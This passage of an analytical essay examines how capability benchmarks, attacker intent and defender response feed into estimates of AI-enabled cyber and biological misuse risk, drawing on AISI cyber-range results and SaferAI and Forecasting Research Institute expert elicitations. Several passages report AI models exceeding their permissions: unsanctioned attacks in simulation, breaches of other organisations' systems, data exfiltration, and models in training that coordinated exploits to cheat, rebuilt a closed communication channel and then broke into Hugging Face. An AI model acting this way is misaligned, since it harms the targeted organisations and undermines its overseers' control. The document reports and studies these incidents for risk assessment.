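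These cases show that capable attackers use AI, but not how often. Developers can see misuse of their own models more easily than misuse of a model running on an attacker's computer. Some activity will therefore become less visible if attackers move to open-weight models, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out.

Crime statistics do not supply the missing information. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026. It had to help with 337 of them, and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. These totals do not separate out the attacks that used AI. Even if they did, an analyst would still need to know how many of those attacks would have happened without AI.

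Richard Horne, chief executive of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that AI had not invented new ways to attack, but had made it possible to find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale. This complicates Lukošiūtė and Swanda's account of impact, which gives particular attention to AI that enables new kinds of attack. If Horne is right, old kinds of attack could do much more damage simply because there are more of them.

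### Motive, target and method

Besides adoption, an analyst needs to know threat actors' intent, which includes their motive and their choice of target and method. Each of these affects the estimate differently.

An attacker's motive, such as money, espionage or ideology, mainly affects how many actors attempt an attack, but it also affects which features of an AI tool they care about. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect large cost savings to attract profit-seeking criminals, and they expect the ability to attack many targets at once to appeal to governments engaged in espionage as well.

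The choice of target affects both the chance of success and the damage. An extortion group might look for small companies with poor security and enough money to pay, while a hostile state might accept a much lower chance of success against a power grid. Horne treated intent and capability as separate judgements in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. He said that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure, and that it was the best positioned to do so. An agency could revise either judgement without changing the other. China has repeatedly denied such accusations.

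Officials sometimes infer whom attackers will target from what an AI model can do. In April 2026, after tests of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, British ministers wrote to businesses saying they expected attackers to target ordinary companies of every size and in every sector. Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* reports that the letter described a shift away from a small pool of highly skilled criminals, because AI tools could now replicate their skills. The tests measured only the model's capability, so the ministers were predicting how people would use it. Their reasoning is plausible, since easier attacks make smaller victims worth the trouble.

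A capability measured by a benchmark matters only if attackers choose a method that uses it. According to the same letter, most successful attacks still exploited simple weaknesses such as outdated software and weak passwords. A criminal who can log in with a guessed password does not need a model that discovers new software flaws. People who fool cameras with masks have also chosen a simple method.

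None of this describes an AI model's own propensity to attack, which researchers have to test separately. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) reported such a test of an OpenAI model. AISI asked GPT-6 Astra to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and observed whether it also attacked systems that were off limits. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so the model could do no real damage, and AISI switched off the filters that would normally block such activity. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Nobody had asked it to, so the result doesn't measure how many criminals want to attack anyone, and a fall in that number would not make the model less likely to attack.

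### A taxonomy of threat actors without their motives

Zhang proposes that developers describe the threat actors they have in mind before they design an evaluation. The taxonomy has six attributes:

- technical sophistication, meaning skill in using and modifying AI models
- prior knowledge of the relevant field, such as microbiology
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure, such as laboratories and computers
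- financial capacity, from under $1,000 to over $10 million
- time horizon, from less than a day to more than six months

Five of the taxonomy's six ratings measure only what an actor is able to do. The sixth, the time horizon, measures how long someone pursues a harmful objective. Zhang illustrates the taxonomy with a radicalised graduate researcher who has access to a university laboratory, and a group of five criminals who want money. The descriptions mention ideology and profit, but the ratings don't record either. If the researcher had the same skills and resources but no wish to hurt anyone, only the time horizon rating would change.

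This omission follows from how Zhang built the taxonomy. The method derives the attributes from a single overarching characteristic, and Zhang chose the capacities that would help adversaries cause harm with AI. Intent is not a capacity, so it was outside the scope. Zhang does not give a reason for leaving it out, and in the introduction recommends combining capability tests with frameworks that examine attackers' objectives.

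The taxonomy probably leaves out motive because it is meant for designing tests. An evaluator imitating the radicalised researcher has to decide whom to recruit, what equipment to provide and how long to let them work. Those choices depend on the attacker's skills and resources, and a volunteer does not have to share the ideology. Leaving out motive is reasonable for this purpose, but it becomes a problem if someone uses the resulting profile to estimate risk, because even a complete set of ratings does not show how many such people exist or whether any of them would attack.

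Zhang also collected the twelve frontier safety policies' descriptions of threat actors, which have the same emphasis. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" who might seek chemical or biological weapons. The AI company Magic describes a malicious actor with three months, $1 million and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate. OpenAI's mention of "terrorists" is among the few that imply a motive. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia do not specifically describe the actors behind either kind of threat. These documents support the critics' claim of neglect better than the phishing figures do, because they show what companies wrote when planning for misuse.

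### Attacks on a network that nobody is defending

Many capability tests leave out defender response because a benchmark has to give every model the same tasks, whereas real defenders change their behaviour when attacked. AISI's tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks, show how much this omission matters.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results from April 2026 on a range called The Last Ones. A model that already has access to a company's network must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

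The network had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real companies often have. The model also faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm, whereas a human attacker who sets one off may be locked out before reaching the next step. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

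AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) explains that the range had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. In December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it every time. Mathur gives the number of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the table compares these results with the earlier ones.

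| Range and date | Results | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts | No active defenders or defensive tools |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview: 6 of 10; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 | No active defenders or defensive tools |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: none | Automated protection on individual computers, but no security team |

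The December result rules out one explanation for the earlier successes, that the models could only break into networks with almost no protection. It does not show how the models would fare against active defenders, because neither people nor AI systems responded to the attacks on Zero Energy, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect, and AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

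The real risk is not necessarily lower than the scores suggest. Haigh also noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. Alarms can also fail to go off. When AISI let AI agents search for weaknesses in a copy of its own systems, one basic commercial alerting product did not flag any of their activity. The models could also do better with more computing power. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its earlier ranges, reports that performance kept improving as the models used more of it, with no sign of levelling off.

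AISI described the Zero Energy results as a floor rather than a ceiling, which is a claim about capability. The same results could overstate how often attacks would succeed against a bank with a round-the-clock security team and understate it for a small company that has not updated its software for years. To estimate the harm, an analyst has to know which kind of target attackers will choose.

### How defenders adapt between attacks

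Defenders also respond over months, sometimes before criminals have the new capability. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations so that they could repair their software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the programme at more than $100 million. TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive'* reports that Mozilla used the model to find 271 vulnerabilities in a version of its Firefox browser, after finding 22 in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The Firefox versions differed, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the models' abilities. Two British government pilot schemes used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

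A vulnerability-discovery benchmark would count Mozilla's result as a dangerous capability, even though it made the browser safer. Whether attackers benefit depends on who finds a flaw first and how quickly users install the fix. Haigh advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, but many cannot because they depend on old equipment that is difficult to update. The same model could therefore make a modern browser safer and an old factory more vulnerable, and a single success rate would not show the difference.

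Defenders can also use AI to investigate a break-in faster, which can limit the damage. CSIS reports that after OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face's systems, the company used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

### Neglect can make an estimate too high or too low

Critics of benchmarks often assume that leaving out intent and defender response exaggerates the risk. In the extortion example, 100 groups cause $50 million of harm a year. Suppose a new model enables another 1,000 groups to carry out the same attack as often and as successfully. An analyst who assumes that every capable group attacks would estimate $550 million. If only 20 of the new groups want to extort money from small companies, the harm is $60 million, about a ninth of the estimate.

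An analyst who ignored the newcomers would estimate $50 million, which is much closer. But if easy profits attracted 300 newcomers, the harm would be $200 million, four times that estimate. The British ministers' warning about attackers outside the small pool of skilled criminals describes this second possibility.

Defender response can even turn an increase in harm into a decrease. If 20 groups joined in, but alarmed companies took precautions that cut the success rate from 5 to 4 per cent, the harm would be $48 million, slightly less than before the model existed. If companies instead relied on security products that failed to detect AI agents, the success rate could rise above 5 per cent. The model's benchmark score would be the same in all these cases.

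Misuse estimates also exclude harm that no threat actor intended, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Four versions of Anthropic's Claude also breached other organisations' systems, and in July 2026 AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a testing system through an anonymity network. A misuse estimate can legitimately exclude such incidents, but anyone who reads it as the total risk from a model's hacking skills will understate that risk.

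Signs of this propensity had appeared earlier at OpenAI. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, weeks before the break-in, models in training received tasks that were accidentally impossible and used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI fixed the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training, but within days the models had recreated their communication channel, which they later used during the attack on Hugging Face.

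## When weighting capability heavily is a mistake and when it is not

Leaving intent and defender response out of an estimate is not a mistake when the answer doesn't depend on them. We can learn a lot from a good capability test about how much worse a new model will make a type of attack, but almost nothing about how much harm that type of attack will do next year.

### The case for relying on capability

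Some industries that have long managed danger set limits on risk itself. In Britain, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI developers mostly set limits on capability instead, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes.

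Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, defend weighting capability heavily for now. They think a limit on risk is better in principle because it refers directly to harm, but they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to determine whether a company may release a model. They recommend that a company decide how much risk it would accept, work out which capabilities would push risk above that limit, and base its decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities.

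Koessler and colleagues also warn that a limit on risk gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. A company with little data on attackers could do this easily by lowering its guess about how many criminals are interested. A test result is harder to dismiss, especially if the company chose the pass mark beforehand. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) also favours capability thresholds, and recommends agreeing on them while designing an evaluation to avoid arguments once the results arrive.

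A capability threshold is not an estimate of harm, but a company setting one needs some view of the other factors that affect harm. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. They point out that this can make thresholds too strict, for example if malicious actors cannot get access to the model or society improves its defences.

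### Level and change

The level of a risk is its size, such as $50 million a year. The change is how much a new model increases or reduces it. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between absolute and marginal risk in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. They consider marginal risk easier to measure because a comparison can be meaningful even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain, as they are for catastrophes, which are rare and depend on circumstances.

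The four-factor formula shows why. Let R0 be the risk before the new model and R1 the risk after it. If the model changes only P, the probability that an attempt succeeds, then

R1/R0 = (N × A × P1 × H) / (N × A × P0 × H) = P1/P0.

The number of actors, the attempts per actor and the harm per success all cancel in the ratio of R1 to R0. In the base case, with 100 criminal groups, raising P from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles the expected loss from $50 million to $100 million. With 20 groups the loss doubles from $10 million to $20 million, and with 500 it doubles from $250 million to $500 million. An analyst can be badly wrong about the number of groups and still be right that the risk doubles, because the error changes R0 and R1 by the same factor. The analyst is therefore right to give P all the weight when estimating this ratio, and leaving out intent is not a mistake.

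The cancellation works for the ratio but not for the difference:

R1 − R0 = N × A × H × (P1 − P0).

The new model adds $10 million of harm a year if there are 20 groups and $250 million if there are 500. Marginal risk is this added harm, and because it depends on the number of groups, a capability test alone cannot measure it in dollars. A safeguard that cost $30 million a year and prevented all of the added harm would be worth the money with 100 or 500 groups, but not with 20.

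The ratio is enough for some decisions, such as choosing between two models that the same attackers would use against the same victims, or checking that a release doesn't raise a risk by more than a permitted percentage. But anyone weighing the added harm against the cost of preventing it also needs to know the level of risk.

Even the ratio requires a test that measures P, which a benchmark score does only indirectly.

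### When the other factors change too

Without the assumption that only P changes, the ratio is

R1/R0 = (N1/N0) × (A1/A0) × (P1/P0) × (H1/H0).

Suppose a model doubles P to 0.10. Easier profits attract another 50 groups, making 150 in total, and alarmed companies then introduce defences that bring P back to 0.05. The loss is

150 × 10 × 0.05 × $1 million = $75 million.

An analyst who relied on the capability test would have predicted $100 million, a third too much. Now suppose the model doesn't make experienced criminals more successful but lets beginners match them. P stays at 0.05, the number of groups rises to 300, and the loss is $150 million. An analyst who looked only for a change in P would have expected the loss to stay at $50 million.

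The model's capability also caused the increase in the second case, but the analyst mistakenly looked for its effects in only one factor. Murray and colleagues avoid this mistake in their cyber models, where a benchmark result can change all four factors. They measure each factor's contribution by the logarithm of the ratio of its new value to its old one, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If the number of groups rises by half and P doubles, the risk triples. P accounts for log 2 / log 3, or 63 per cent, of the increase on this scale, and the number of groups accounts for the rest.

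None of the four factors was consistently the main cause of the increase across the nine scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled. A factor that was crucial in one scenario could make little difference in another, or reduce the risk. Most of these estimates came from language models prompted to act as cybersecurity experts, and the researchers call the results illustrative. The results are weak evidence about the size of any effect, but they give an analyst no reason to assume that only P will change.

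That assumption is most plausible over short periods and for attackers whose numbers don't depend on AI. An intelligence agency is unlikely to double its staff in the month after a model's release. But over several years, criminals can recruit and defenders can replace old systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers it feasible to set capability thresholds for current and near-future models, but expects developers to revise them repeatedly because society's infrastructure is adapting to AI.

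#### The choice of baseline

The ratio also depends on the baseline an analyst chooses. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies specify this baseline inconsistently. It is sometimes a world without modern AI systems and sometimes a world that already has the most dangerous existing models. Suppose existing models have raised P from 0.05 to 0.10, and a new one raises it to 0.11. The risk is then 2.2 times what it was without AI, but only 1.1 times what it was just before the release.

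Small increases can add up. Ten releases that each raised the risk by 10 per cent would multiply it by 2.6, taking the loss from $50 million to $130 million, even though each developer could truthfully report a small change. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect. They found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Such an organisation might weaken its safeguards because a competitor had released a similar model with weaker ones.

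An online post, *marginal risk is bs*, dismisses the idea of marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It gives the example of a biology laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic each month. That is about an 11 per cent chance each year, which would be alarming even if several other laboratories had equally poor security.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the opposite case for models that anyone can download. If such a model only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible, it adds little risk, but the framework cautions that a comparison at release doesn't establish how much harm could follow. The two positions are compatible, because a release can add little to a risk that is already far too high. A developer therefore has to report both the overall risk and the marginal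 risk that a release adds. Anthropic's 2026 policy commits the company to publishing assessments of both every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

### How little a better test narrows the level

In an estimate of the level of risk, none of the four factors cancels out, so the uncertainty in all of them carries through to the answer. A simple calculation shows how much each factor matters.

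We assume that the factors are independent and that each is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. An estimate of a factor is then as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, which suits quantities that analysts can misjudge by large multiples. Slob (1994), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*, points out that lognormal uncertainties are very common in risk assessment and can be combined with a desk calculator.

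The standard deviations below are invented and are in log10 units, so 1 means a factor of ten. The base-case values are the medians. The last column shows how uncertain the total risk would remain if an analyst knew that one factor perfectly.

| Factor | Median | Standard deviation (log10) | 90% range | Remaining 90% range for the total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, number of actors | 100 | 0.7 | 7 to 1,400 | 39-fold either way |
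| A, attempts per actor per year | 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 to 66 | 60-fold either way |
| P, probability of success | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.023 to 0.107 | 86-fold either way |
| H, harm per success | $1 million | 0.8 | $48,000 to $21 million | 28-fold either way |

The variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, add up. The standard deviation of the total risk is therefore

√(0.7² + 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.8²) = √1.42 = 1.19.

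A 90 per cent range extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the median, which here means about 91-fold either way, from $550,000 to $4.6 billion a year. Knowing P perfectly from a flawless capability test would remove only 0.2² from the sum and lower the standard deviation to √1.38, or 1.17. The range would still be about 86-fold either way, from $580,000 to $4.3 billion. Knowing the harm per success perfectly would instead reduce the range to 28-fold either way.

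The result depends on the invented figures, in which P is by far the best-known factor. In their own models, Murray and colleagues found that the four factors contributed about equally to the overall uncertainty. If each contributed a quarter of the variance in this example, knowing P perfectly would reduce the range from 91-fold to 50-fold. That would be worthwhile, but the estimate would still be extremely uncertain.

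The factors may not be independent either. If the conditions that attract more groups also lead each group to attack more often, the errors in N and A will tend to go in the same direction. A correlation of 0.5 between them would widen the original range to about 154-fold. Murray and colleagues partly allow for this by taking all the factors in each simulation run from the same expert.

Estimates of the change in risk can be far more precise than estimates of the risk itself. If only P changes, and the analyst's best estimate is that it will double, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the log10 of the ratio, the 90 per cent range for R1/R0 is 0.94 to 4.3. The analyst can then be fairly confident about how much the model will multiply the risk while having almost no idea whether the risk is nearer $1 million or $1 billion.

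### A test for excessive weight

A critic who says analysts give capability too much weight has to say how much weight would be right. In *Decision Under Conflict* (1990), Amos Tversky, who studied anchoring with Kahneman, counts a variable as overweighted only "in comparison to the appropriate normative theory", which is a theory of how people should judge.

Weighting capability evidence heavily in a risk estimate is a mistake when the weight exceeds what the evidence's reliability and relevance justify. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements would agree. Relevance is how closely the thing measured corresponds to what the analyst wants to know.

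The rule can be made numerical with the same log10 units. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the analyst's initial estimate, *m* the measurement error in the new evidence, and *g* the uncertainty caused by the gap between what the test measures and what the analyst wants to know. If these errors are independent and lognormal, the justified weight is

w = s² / (s² + m² + g²).

The weight is how far the analyst should move from the initial estimate toward the new evidence, as a share of the distance between them on a logarithmic scale. A weight of 0 means ignoring the evidence, and a weight of 1 means accepting it completely.

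Suppose an analyst puts P at 0.05, with *s* = 0.5. A model then solves 60 per cent of a test with 40 exercises, so *m* is about 0.06. Taken at face value, the score implies a P of 0.60. If we use invented values for *g*, the justified estimate depends heavily on what the exercises were.

| What the test contains | *g* | Justified weight | Justified estimate of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on realistic copies of defended company networks | 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
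| General hacking exercises | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Puzzles of a kind that attackers rarely face | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

An analyst who raised the estimate to 0.30 would be giving the score a weight of about 0.72. That weight is justified for the realistic attacks but is more than twice what is justified for the general exercises. Two people who disagree about whether the analyst is biased should therefore compare their values for *g*. Those values are also judgements, but researchers can check them against how well past scores predicted the success of real attacks.

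#### A precise score with little relevance

The puzzles in the last row are the first hard case. Evaluators could expand the test from 40 exercises to 400, which would cut the measurement error by about two-thirds. If the model still solved 60 per cent, the justified weight would remain 0.10, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the gap between puzzles and attacks. It would be a mistake to give the score much more weight because the test was larger.

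People can also give precise evidence too little weight. Tversky describes experiments with Dale Griffin that suggest people respond too much to how extreme evidence is and too little to how reliable it is. Participants estimating a probability from a sample were overconfident when a small sample gave a lopsided result and underconfident when a large sample gave a moderate one. Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues later used this distinction to study trading in laboratory markets in *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* (2001). AI risk analysts may likewise overreact to a dramatic result from a few test runs and underreact to years of crime records that show a small but steady rise in attacks.

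Tversky also reports an experiment that suggests why benchmark scores in particular might receive too much weight. Participants predicted the 1987 market value of 12 companies, either in dollars or as a rank, from each company's 1986 market value in dollars and its rank by profits. Those who predicted in dollars put twice as much relative weight on the 1986 value as those who predicted a rank. People gave more weight to information on the same scale as their answer. Benchmark scores and success rates are both percentages, so a score may influence an estimate of P because of the shared scale, regardless of how relevant the score is. This is a conjecture, since the experiment did not involve risk estimates.

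#### A vague report that could settle the question

Now suppose a new model doubles P to 0.10, while a police informant reports that "most" of the 100 groups have given up extorting small companies. If "most" means between 60 and 95 groups, between 5 and 40 remain, and the loss will be between $5 million and $40 million. The report is too vague to give a precise estimate, but if it is true, the loss will fall below the original $50 million despite the better model.

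But the informant may be wrong. Suppose 80 groups have given up if the report is true and none have if it is false. The expected loss falls below $50 million only if the report is more than 62.5 per cent likely to be true. At 90 per cent, the expected loss is $28 million and the report should outweigh the capability test. At 30 per cent, it is $76 million. An analyst who dismissed a reliable report because it contained no figures would give it too little weight, while one who accepted an unreliable report because its story was convincing would give intent too much weight. Tversky's example of the second error is judging a letter of recommendation by its warmth instead of its writer's credibility.

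The report's relevance also depends on the question. If the groups gave up because of arrests unrelated to the model, the number of groups would be the same with or without the model. That number would cancel out when the analyst compared the two cases, so even a completely reliable report should not change the estimate that the model doubles the risk. If the groups gave up because the model's release had led companies to improve their defences, the report would matter for the comparison as well.

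## What AI risk studies show about anchoring on benchmarks

Researchers have begun using expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' numerical judgements, to turn AI test results into probabilities of harm. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has used it for cyberattacks, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has used it for epidemics. These studies are the closest thing to direct evidence on whether risk analysts give benchmark scores too much weight, although none of the researchers set out to measure anchoring on benchmarks.

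### SaferAI's pilot study

SaferAI's pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025), dealt with a single step in one type of cyberattack. In this attack, a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company, installs malware on its systems and then steals data or money. The model of the attack has six steps: the number of such groups, the attempts each makes per year, the probabilities of success at three successive stages, and the damage.

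The experts estimated only the fourth step, the probability that the group develops and deploys working malware. They assumed the phishing had already succeeded and that the group had full access to the AI model. Because the question specified a group attacking a particular kind of company, intent could not affect the answer. The pilot can therefore show how experts interpret a benchmark, but not whether they neglect intent.

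The researchers chose five of Cybench's 40 exercises and presented them in order of difficulty, measured by the fastest human team's time. For each exercise, the experts imagined that it was the hardest one an AI model could solve, and estimated the group's chance of success with that model's help. The researchers told the experts that the chance without AI was 25 per cent, a figure that professional forecasters had supplied for another study.

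Each exercise took 15 minutes. The experts spent half that time reading and estimating alone, then discussed one another's figures in one of two groups and gave a final estimate. Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers excluded two of the seven for misunderstanding the question, which left five. The workshop's participants included Lukošiūtė and Swanda, the critics of cyber evaluations, and one of the pilot's co-authors.

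The experts put the chance of success at 30 to 35 per cent with the models of that time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve the hardest exercises. The table gives averages of the final estimates that Murray and colleagues published for the five experts.

| What the exercise involves | Fastest human team | Group A (3 experts) | Group B (2 experts) | All five |
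|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing a malicious script | 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% | 27% |
| Exploiting a memory flaw in a network tool | 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% | 36% |
| Getting round restrictions on Python code | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Escaping a more secure Python environment | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Getting past a web application's firewall | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

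#### The order of the exercises and the 25 per cent baseline

The estimates mostly rise with difficulty, as they should if harder exercises call for more useful skills. But some participants said the order of the exercises had inclined them to give a higher estimate each time. An expert who has just written 45 per cent may anchor on that answer and feel obliged to write more for a harder exercise, whatever it involves.

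The individual answers suggest that the experts considered the content of each exercise as well as its place in the sequence. The third exercise took the fastest human team nearly three times as long as the second, yet nobody in Group A raised their estimate for it. One expert stayed at 45 per cent, while the others went from 45 to 40 and from 35 to 32. The expert who went down to 40 said that the third exercise was tedious rather than creative, and that there was already extensive literature on getting round Python's restrictions.

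The 25 per cent baseline could have biased estimates in the opposite direction. For the easiest exercise, all five final estimates lay between 25.5 and 28 per cent. One expert reasoned that attackers with a 25 per cent chance of success probably already had the skills this exercise tested, which is a sensible way to use an informative anchor. But on the harder exercises, an expert who started from 25 per cent and adjusted upwards too little would have underestimated the uplift. Everyone saw the same baseline and the same order, so we can't tell from the results how large either effect was, or whether the two cancelled out.

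#### Why the two groups disagreed

Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve difficult exercises would help them greatly. Group B replied, in effect, that the exercises were isolated puzzles, while writing real malware requires solving many connected problems at once. They added that few people know how to use a model effectively for such work.

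On the hardest exercise, the two groups' averages differed by 34 percentage points. Moving from the easiest exercise to the hardest raised the average of all five experts by 31 points. The experts' views about what the benchmark meant therefore mattered about as much as the level of performance they were imagining. In the formula for justified weight, they disagreed about *g*, the gap between what the test measures and what the analyst wants to know. At least one group must have given the benchmark the wrong weight, but the pilot doesn't show which.

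Discussion may have widened the difference, because each expert heard only their own group's arguments. On the fourth exercise, one member of Group A began at 40 per cent and moved to 55 after a discussion with colleagues who had started at 55 and 60. In Group B, one expert wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard the task was to whether it was "representative of a real network environment". We can't tell whether these experts responded to good arguments or to other people's numbers. The groups may also have differed from the start, because the researchers assigned people by employer instead of at random.

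#### What defence the experts assumed

Participants asked what level of defence they should assume, how well the criminals could use AI and how much time they had. The scenario left all three open, and the researchers noticed that experts were making slightly different assumptions. Two members of Group A wrote that the model in the second exercise might not help much with evading security software. Both considered defenders without being asked to, but each had to decide for themselves what defences to assume.

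Murray and colleagues conclude that building more exercises of this kind will not help. They suggest that the greatest uncertainty may come from not knowing which measurements matter for real attacks, rather than from having too few. This resembles the critics' complaint about the streetlight effect, though Murray and colleagues want to use benchmarks in risk estimates.

### Estimating the number of attackers from a test score

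SaferAI's larger study, published in December 2025, extended the method to complete attacks. Murray and colleagues built nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached, nine agreed to make estimates for a single model, which covered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. That model alone required up to 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. For the other eight models, the researchers simulated experts by instructing Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as each of five invented cybersecurity specialists.

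The experts estimated how all four factors, including the number of actors, would change with an AI model's performance on one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench. BountyBench is a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities that companies had paid outsiders to find. For the number of actors, the experts were in effect estimating how many criminal groups would carry out this kind of attack if they had an AI model that could solve a given exercise.

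Only the benchmark exercise changed from one question to the next. The researchers did not ask how the number of groups would change if the police made more arrests or governments banned ransom payments. They also left intent out of the main dimensions for choosing scenarios, reasoning that the type of attacker and the method of attack determined it. The study examined the number of attackers only in relation to AI capability, which is a streetlight effect in the choice of questions. This effect would have occurred even if every expert had answered perfectly, with no anchoring.

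The estimates also varied in a way that fits the critics' argument. Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of actors or the damage per attack, than about probabilities of success. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the exercises got harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed roughly the same. A hacking exercise may provide less evidence about how many criminals there will be than about whether one of them will succeed. But Murray and colleagues caution that the pattern could be a mathematical artefact, because only probabilities have an upper limit.

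The simulated experts had similar difficulty with quantities. Their estimates of probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. Together, these differences meant that the increase in risk implied by the human experts' estimates could be more than ten times as large as that implied by the simulated experts'. A panel can therefore disagree widely about the harm even when it agrees closely about how AI affects an attacker's chance of success.

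The experts did not all treat the supplied numbers in the same way. One gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline for that factor, apparently ignoring it. Another gave the same estimate for one factor in every exercise. Murray and colleagues describe this as breaking the usual pattern, but the expert may have concluded that hacking skill made no difference to that factor. If so, treating the answer as a mistake would give capability too much weight.

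The researchers again suspected that the way they presented the exercises had affected the answers. They showed the human experts all the exercises at once, which may have encouraged steadily rising estimates. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder exercise. This might have been an error, or their estimates might have depended more on whether the exercise was relevant to the particular step in the attack.

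If the mostly simulated estimates are right, an analyst who treated the benchmark score as settling the question would be overconfident, because all four factors still contributed to the uncertainty after the researchers fixed the score.

Because the models leave out new defences, their estimates will tend to be too high if defenders adapt, even if the experts interpret the benchmark well. However, in two of the nine models, the estimated risk was lower with the best AI systems of the time than without AI. The simulated experts explained that AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down, but part of the drop occurred because the experts' ranges were narrower than the baseline's.

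Murray and colleagues acknowledge a risk of anchoring in a different part of the study. An outside expert reviewed each baseline model, and seeing the finished figures may have biased the reviewers' judgements towards them. The anchor would be the researchers' estimate of the world without AI rather than a benchmark score, but it could still affect later estimates because the experts who estimated uplift started from these baselines.

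### A virology test and the risk of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of the final harm itself. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then re-estimated that probability for 13 hypothetical AI capabilities, including one based on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing problems in virology experiments.

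The researchers also asked participants to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and then to suppose that safeguards were added. AI companies would keep their leading models closed and stop users from getting around their restrictions, and the law would require suppliers of synthetic DNA and similar materials to screen customers and orders. The experts' median estimates were as follows.

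| Condition | Annual risk | Compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 1 |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on the test | 1.5% | 5 times |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 4.2 times |
| The same, with safeguards and screening | 0.4% | 1.3 times |

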